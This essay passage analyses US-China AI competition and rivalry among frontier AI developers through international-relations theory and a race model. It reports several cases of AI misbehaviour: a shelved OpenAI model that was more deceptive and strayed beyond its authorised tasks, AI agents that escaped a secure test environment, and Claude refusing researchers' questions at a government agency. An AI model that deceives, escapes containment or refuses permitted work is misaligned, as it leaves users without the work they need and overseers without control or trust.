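China's armed forces are buying AI from a wide range of suppliers. Researchers at Georgetown University counted more than 2,800 AI-related military contract notices from 2023 and 2024. Under any realist theory, a state facing the American military would want such technology, and the notices do not show whether China plans to attack anyone or defend itself. They do show that Xi's support for cooperation has not slowed China's military competition with the United States.

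### Two AI empires and what AGI would add

In an October 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt argue that the United States and China have become AI empires. Infobae, an Argentine news site, summarises their reasoning.

1. Both countries had imperial features before the AI race, such as America's alliances and currency, and China's industrial power and control over infrastructure abroad.
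2. Ordinary software was cheap to copy, but better AI requires huge amounts of energy, minerals, chips and money. This makes power depend on scarce resources again.
3. Poorer countries supply minerals and cheap labour, for instance to label data, and buy back expensive finished products.
4. The two powers can cut others off from chips, minerals and models, much as Britain once controlled coaling stations and telegraph cables.
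5. Empires usually fall because defending them exhausts their money, their subjects' consent or their elites' loyalty. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt expect money to matter most.

They think each empire also justifies itself with a story. Washington offers "trusted" technology through Pax Silica, while Beijing presents open models as a gift to the world. Their account of empire fits the evidence on chips and rare earths well. It fits open-weight models less well, because an empire can withhold the next version but cannot cut off a model that its subjects have already downloaded.

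The evidence on spending is also hard to interpret. Large American technology companies committed more than $600 billion to investment in 2026, while China would spend $295 billion over five years, or about $59 billion a year, under a preliminary plan. The American figure is about ten times the annual Chinese one, but the Chinese figure covers only a state-run network of data centres and leaves out private investment. The figures also don't show which country will run out of money first, because the American companies are borrowing much of what they spend.

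CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) is more cautious about what AI can do for either country. It assumes that human-level AI is imminent or already exists, but a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. This could fail if AI could not do the necessary tasks, or if it cost more than other ways of doing them. The paper examines five ways such AI could change the balance of power between the two countries: economic growth, influence over information, new weapons, loss of control over the AI, and political upheaval. The last two could weaken the country that reached human-level AI first.

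CNAS's recommendations combine realist and liberal ideas. It wants the United States to talk to China about AI, and to offer other countries alternatives that respect their right to choose. But it also wants Washington to run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing human-level AI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Each measure may be prudent by itself, but together they could confirm Chinese fears that the United States would never accept coming second, which would make the talks less useful. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for such talks.

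### Rules for autonomous weapons

Talks about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, are a more direct test of whether leading states will accept limits on military AI. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start writing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text. The Science Diplomat reported that month that the governments had not decided whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

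Realists would expect a country with strong military AI to prefer rules it could ignore, and the American proposal fits this. China has sounded more willing to accept limits. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. It later defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly. Among other criteria, a weapon would have to be impossible to switch off once launched, so the ban would cover hardly any weapons an army would want. China's position therefore offers little evidence of self-restraint either.

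Liberals can point out that both countries allowed the process to continue, and that states sometimes come to accept rules they helped write. But agreeing to negotiate did not require either country to give up a weapon. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it to begin work by October 2027. On that schedule, the command should be operating about a year before the experts' text is due.

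## Whether the theories fit competing AI developers

Private companies build most of the models that give the United States and China their power in AI. The main American *frontier developers* (companies that build the most capable models) are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Their rivalry looks much like great-power politics. There are only a few of them, and none can be sure what the others' unreleased models can do or how the others would use a large lead. Each expects enormous rewards for whoever gets far ahead. They also make public promises about safety, but nobody can force them to keep most of these.

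If AI developers closely resemble states, realists would expect them to keep their promises while doing so puts them at little disadvantage, and to exploit a lead when they get one. Liberals would expect them to accept common rules if each could trust the others to comply.

### Companies under a government

Unlike states, developers are subject to governments and courts, so they do not compete in anarchy. Customers can sue them, regulators can fine them, and a government can stop buying from them or try to take them over. A court can also reverse a takeover, which no court can do for a country under occupation. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him return it within two months.

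A company also has less to lose than a state. Mearsheimer's great powers seek dominance because they fear conquest, whereas a failed AI developer goes bankrupt or merges with a competitor, and its engineers soon find other jobs. Most employees probably fear failure less than states fear conquest, though a founder who believes that the first advanced AI will decide the future may fear it just as much.

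Structural realists treat a state as a single actor, which is a poor description of a company that depends on its investors and staff. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, invested $41 billion in OpenAI, and The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* notes that OpenAI has dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. The change in wording may mean little, but an investor of that size expects a return. Staff can be just as powerful, because they can overrule a company's board by threatening to join another company, while soldiers can rarely overrule their government by threatening to join another army. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

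### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of rivalry between AI developers, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The paper predates both OpenAI and Anthropic.

1. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and some maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
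3. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

If e is 0, teams do not mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

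Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, and e is 1. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.2, and the weaker team could win with a safety level just under 0.3. It would do so, because it gets nothing if the other team wins. The stronger team can protect its lead only by cutting its safety level to 0.3, so that the weaker team could not overtake it even with no precautions. The stronger team then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

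With e at 0.5, the stronger team can keep its safety at 0.6. The weaker team would still have to cut its safety below 0.3 to win, but its rival's win is now worth 0.3 to it (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try. The chance of disaster falls to 40%. In both cases, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, so a bigger lead makes the leader more careful.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, s is 0.5. A team that cut its safety to 0.49 would win about one percentage point more often, and each extra win is worth 0.5. But it would also lose 0.01 of safety in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change.

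The table applies the paper's formulas with μ at 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

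Information about capability also makes the race more dangerous, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Liberals may find this awkward, because Keohane thought institutions helped states cooperate by giving them information about what the others were doing. But the teams in the model learn only how capable their rivals are. They cannot make safety agreements and check that everyone is keeping them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous outcome, and warn that secrecy would make it harder to build the trust this requires. A race might therefore speed up if developers published benchmark scores, and slow down if they let outsiders audit their safeguards.

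In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a real developer in third place might also cause one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies this problem for states. In its model, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderately hostile. A very hostile rivalry can remove that caution. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that precautions only slow a team down, but precautions may also attract customers who prefer an AI system that does what they ask.

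### Why safety is not like defence

Alex Ray tried a more direct comparison with international relations in *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Ray treats work on AI capabilities as attack and work on AI safety as defence, then asks Jervis's two questions: whether investing in capabilities brings more advantage than investing in safety, and whether outsiders can tell which one a developer is investing in. Ray thinks investing in capabilities brings more advantage and outsiders cannot tell, which would put developers in the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds.

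But Ray also says the analogy "feels weak" and has trouble imagining how being safe would give a developer an advantage. Recruits, partners and the public may reward a company for safety, but only for how safe it appears.

Jervis's defences also protect the state that builds them, as a fortress keeps out its neighbours. Anthropic's safety work protects everyone from Anthropic's models but does not protect Anthropic from OpenAI's. Safety is therefore closer to a public good, which companies provide too little of because others get most of the benefit. Developers would provide too little safety even if they did not fear each other, so reassuring them about each other's intentions would solve only part of the problem.

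### Promises that became expensive

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made the unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's database of AI policy documents. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

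OpenAI's current principles, set out in April in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), do not contain this promise. In them, OpenAI says only that it expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. The new principles do not mention the charter, so its formal status is unclear. Altman's general reason for changing principles is that OpenAI must be able to adapt to an unpredictable future. A less flattering explanation is that the promise was easy to make in 2018, when nobody was close to human-level AI, and that keeping it now could mean losing the business. In any case, the promise never bound OpenAI tightly, because OpenAI would have decided which projects counted as value-aligned.

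Anthropic made a more specific promise in 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with two lists, one of things it plans to do whatever its competitors do, and one of things the whole industry should do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company says it "cannot commit" to following the second list unilaterally.

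Its main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the US government had come to care more about competitiveness than safety, and that no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. A RAND report, for example, describes the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

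Critics saw a broken promise. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them now consider all developers' safety pledges worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky is right about what the policy said, but the critics have a point about its value, because a pledge that a company may drop when its rivals do not follow suit cannot restrain it in a race, when holding back would hurt it most.

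Anthropic gives commercial pressure as part of its explanation for dropping its binding safety promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company kept the safeguards it had already introduced, at what it calls reasonable cost, against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. It dropped the promise before reaching the safety levels that would have cost far more. Similarly, the United States accepted limits from its allies in the Kosovo war but avoided them in Afghanistan.

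The old policy still had effects that a strict realist would not expect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic cannot undo these legal requirements by weakening its own pledge.

### Holding back a model

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, looks more like self-restraint. Anthropic gave up sales by offering the model first to a limited group, so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

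Anthropic also had selfish reasons to be careful. A major hack carried out with its model could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, and withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is good publicity. If it lacked enough chips to run Mythos for everyone, it would have had to limit access anyway. These motives are compatible with a sincere wish to prevent harm, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered. The restricted release also let Anthropic decide whose software got repaired first, much as the government in the opening case rations access to AI.

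Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people want. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

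A model like that is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have had little to gain from selling it. Two days earlier, Fortune had reported that the company was pausing training for the second time after its AI agents escaped a secure test environment, and another failure would have been embarrassing. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Even so, the episode counts against the bleakest results of the race model, in which closely matched teams take almost no precautions.

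### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon demanded to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic's Amodei refused to drop the company's contractual limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government cut the company off on 27 February 2026, three days after Anthropic weakened its safety pledge. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, on terms that Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* calls "functionally identical".

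OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives two reasons for the deal: the armed forces need strong AI because potential adversaries are using it more, and OpenAI wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the developers. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, and told the government that it opposed calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the label for a supplier that might endanger military systems.

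A simpler explanation is that OpenAI won a customer its closest competitor had just lost, and pleased an administration that had shown it would punish companies that refused it. OpenAI gave up little by supporting Anthropic.

The terms also probably differed. OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the Pentagon from using the models to direct autonomous weapons only where law or policy already requires human control. Anthropic had objected that the law has not kept up with what AI can do, such as combining public data about people. On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data the government buys. OpenAI also runs the models only in the cloud and controls their safety filters. These are real limits, but they rely more on current law than Anthropic would accept.

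Whatever OpenAI's motives, the Pentagon still got a frontier model, and Anthropic was worse off for refusing. This is the collective action problem that Anthropic had just described. The situation also resembles that of small countries that, in Wohlforth's account, side with a very strong one.

Anthropic then sued, an option no small country has. In August a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully under one law, which applies only if the supplier has a bad motive. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a second law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the second law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

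Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence that persuaded the judges. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but other government departments may still buy it.

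Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

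If the ruling stands, it will also weaken Patell and Guest's proposal to reassure foreign rivals with a sovereignty clause in model specifications. The Pentagon would have a legal reason to replace a model that refused a military operation because of the clause with one that obeyed. The clause would therefore need the support of the government that rivals distrust to survive.

### Whether developers may agree to slow down

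Developers could escape the race by slowing down together. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the leading companies work out a coordinated way to pause (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, 2026). In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. On 12 September Amodei urged the industry in an essay to cooperate on slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*, 2026).

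Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued all four. They argue that competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly harm customers, just as competitors who agree on prices do (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to companies using "collective restraint" in place of individual responsibility, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation.

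The suit may fail because publicly agreeing with an essay is not obviously a contract. But even a weak case can make company lawyers nervous about future conversations. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

The United States and China could agree to slow down without anyone's permission, but no one could enforce the agreement. American developers may need their government's permission to agree, but the government could then enforce what they agreed to. In the race model with two teams that know nothing about each other's capabilities, and both μ and e at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a regulator made both choose 0.9, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 10% and each team would still win half the time. Each team's expected payoff would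 rise from 0.25 to 0.45, so both should welcome the rule. But neither would follow it without enforcement, because each could still gain by lowering its own safety level.

No common authority governs AI developers in different countries. An American regulator cannot bind DeepSeek, for example. Realist theory therefore applies much better to such developers than to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both American.

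### Who describes the rivalry with China as a race

Developers can influence the government even though it has power over them. Musk helps lead Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future military technology whose work a judge called "entirely opaque", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). He also runs one of Anthropic's competitors. The organisation managing the project says that participants gain no advantage in winning contracts.

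Developers have also helped to shape the idea that the United States is in a race with China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have each described the race in a way that supports what they want from the government. In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI warned that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted works and American ones could not. Anthropic also responded, asking for tighter controls on chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei had already proposed a coalition of democracies to stay ahead of autocracies. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued that America would win by selling more of them to China.

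Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an arms race has helped AI companies lower the safety standards that society expects of military technology. A 2023 essay in TIME similarly warned that such talk strengthens the case of people who want to race for money or fame. It compared AI developers to people on thin ice, where anyone who rushes ahead endangers everyone.

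American officials worried about Chinese technology long before ChatGPT, so none of this shows that developers invented the rivalry. China's later use of Claude to attack foreign organisations gave officials good reason to worry. It is also hard to measure how much the companies' arguments changed policy, because officials often wanted to hear those arguments.

The July statement points the other way, since its signatories asked Washington to help slow AI down worldwide. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed, including that the signatories were naive about China and that they wanted rules to protect their own companies. A realist would make the second objection too, because a leader that fears being overtaken has a reason to freeze the present ranking. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier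 Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public days before its June proposal, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. This is weak evidence of a selfish motive, because although a warning about the power of its models might impress investors, a promise to build them more slowly probably would not.

### What a dominant developer would do

Suppose one American developer got a year ahead of all the others. Anthropic addressed this situation in an appendix to version 3.0 of its policy. It promised that if it has a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It made a similar promise for when all its competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from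 July, still has an appendix of commitments about competitors.

These promises could soon matter. One sign of a highly capable model is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, which is close to double, though the two baselines may differ.

Such a promise could be sincere, because in the race model a team with a large lead can be careful and still win. But Anthropic would decide for itself whether it was in the lead, and the promise ends when it stops believing that it is. Like the United States promising restraint to China, Anthropic made the promise before it had the power in question.

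The promise also covers only catastrophic risk. A developer could keep its models safe and still exploit its position, for example by reserving its best model for its own research, raising prices, or cutting off customers that might become competitors. Antitrust law is supposed to prevent some of this, but it would do less to stop a company from using its AI to win over legislators or learn officials' secrets. Altman has compared human-level AI to a "ring of power" and thinks nobody should have it, but OpenAI is still trying to build it.

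The government would probably not leave a leading developer alone. As the developer's lead grew, the government would have more reason to take control, which it could do without nationalising the company. Washington's June 2026 order to cut off foreign users shows that it can force a developer to hold back, and its punishment of Anthropic for setting its own limits shows that it can penalise restraint it dislikes.

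If a developer's lead grew slowly and in public, its government would probably absorb much of its power through contracts, export rules and reviews. Other countries would then worry about how that government behaved, and the theories about states would apply again. This is less certain if the lead came suddenly and inside the company, where officials might not notice it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A developer whose AI improved much faster than officials could react might be impossible to restrain for a time.
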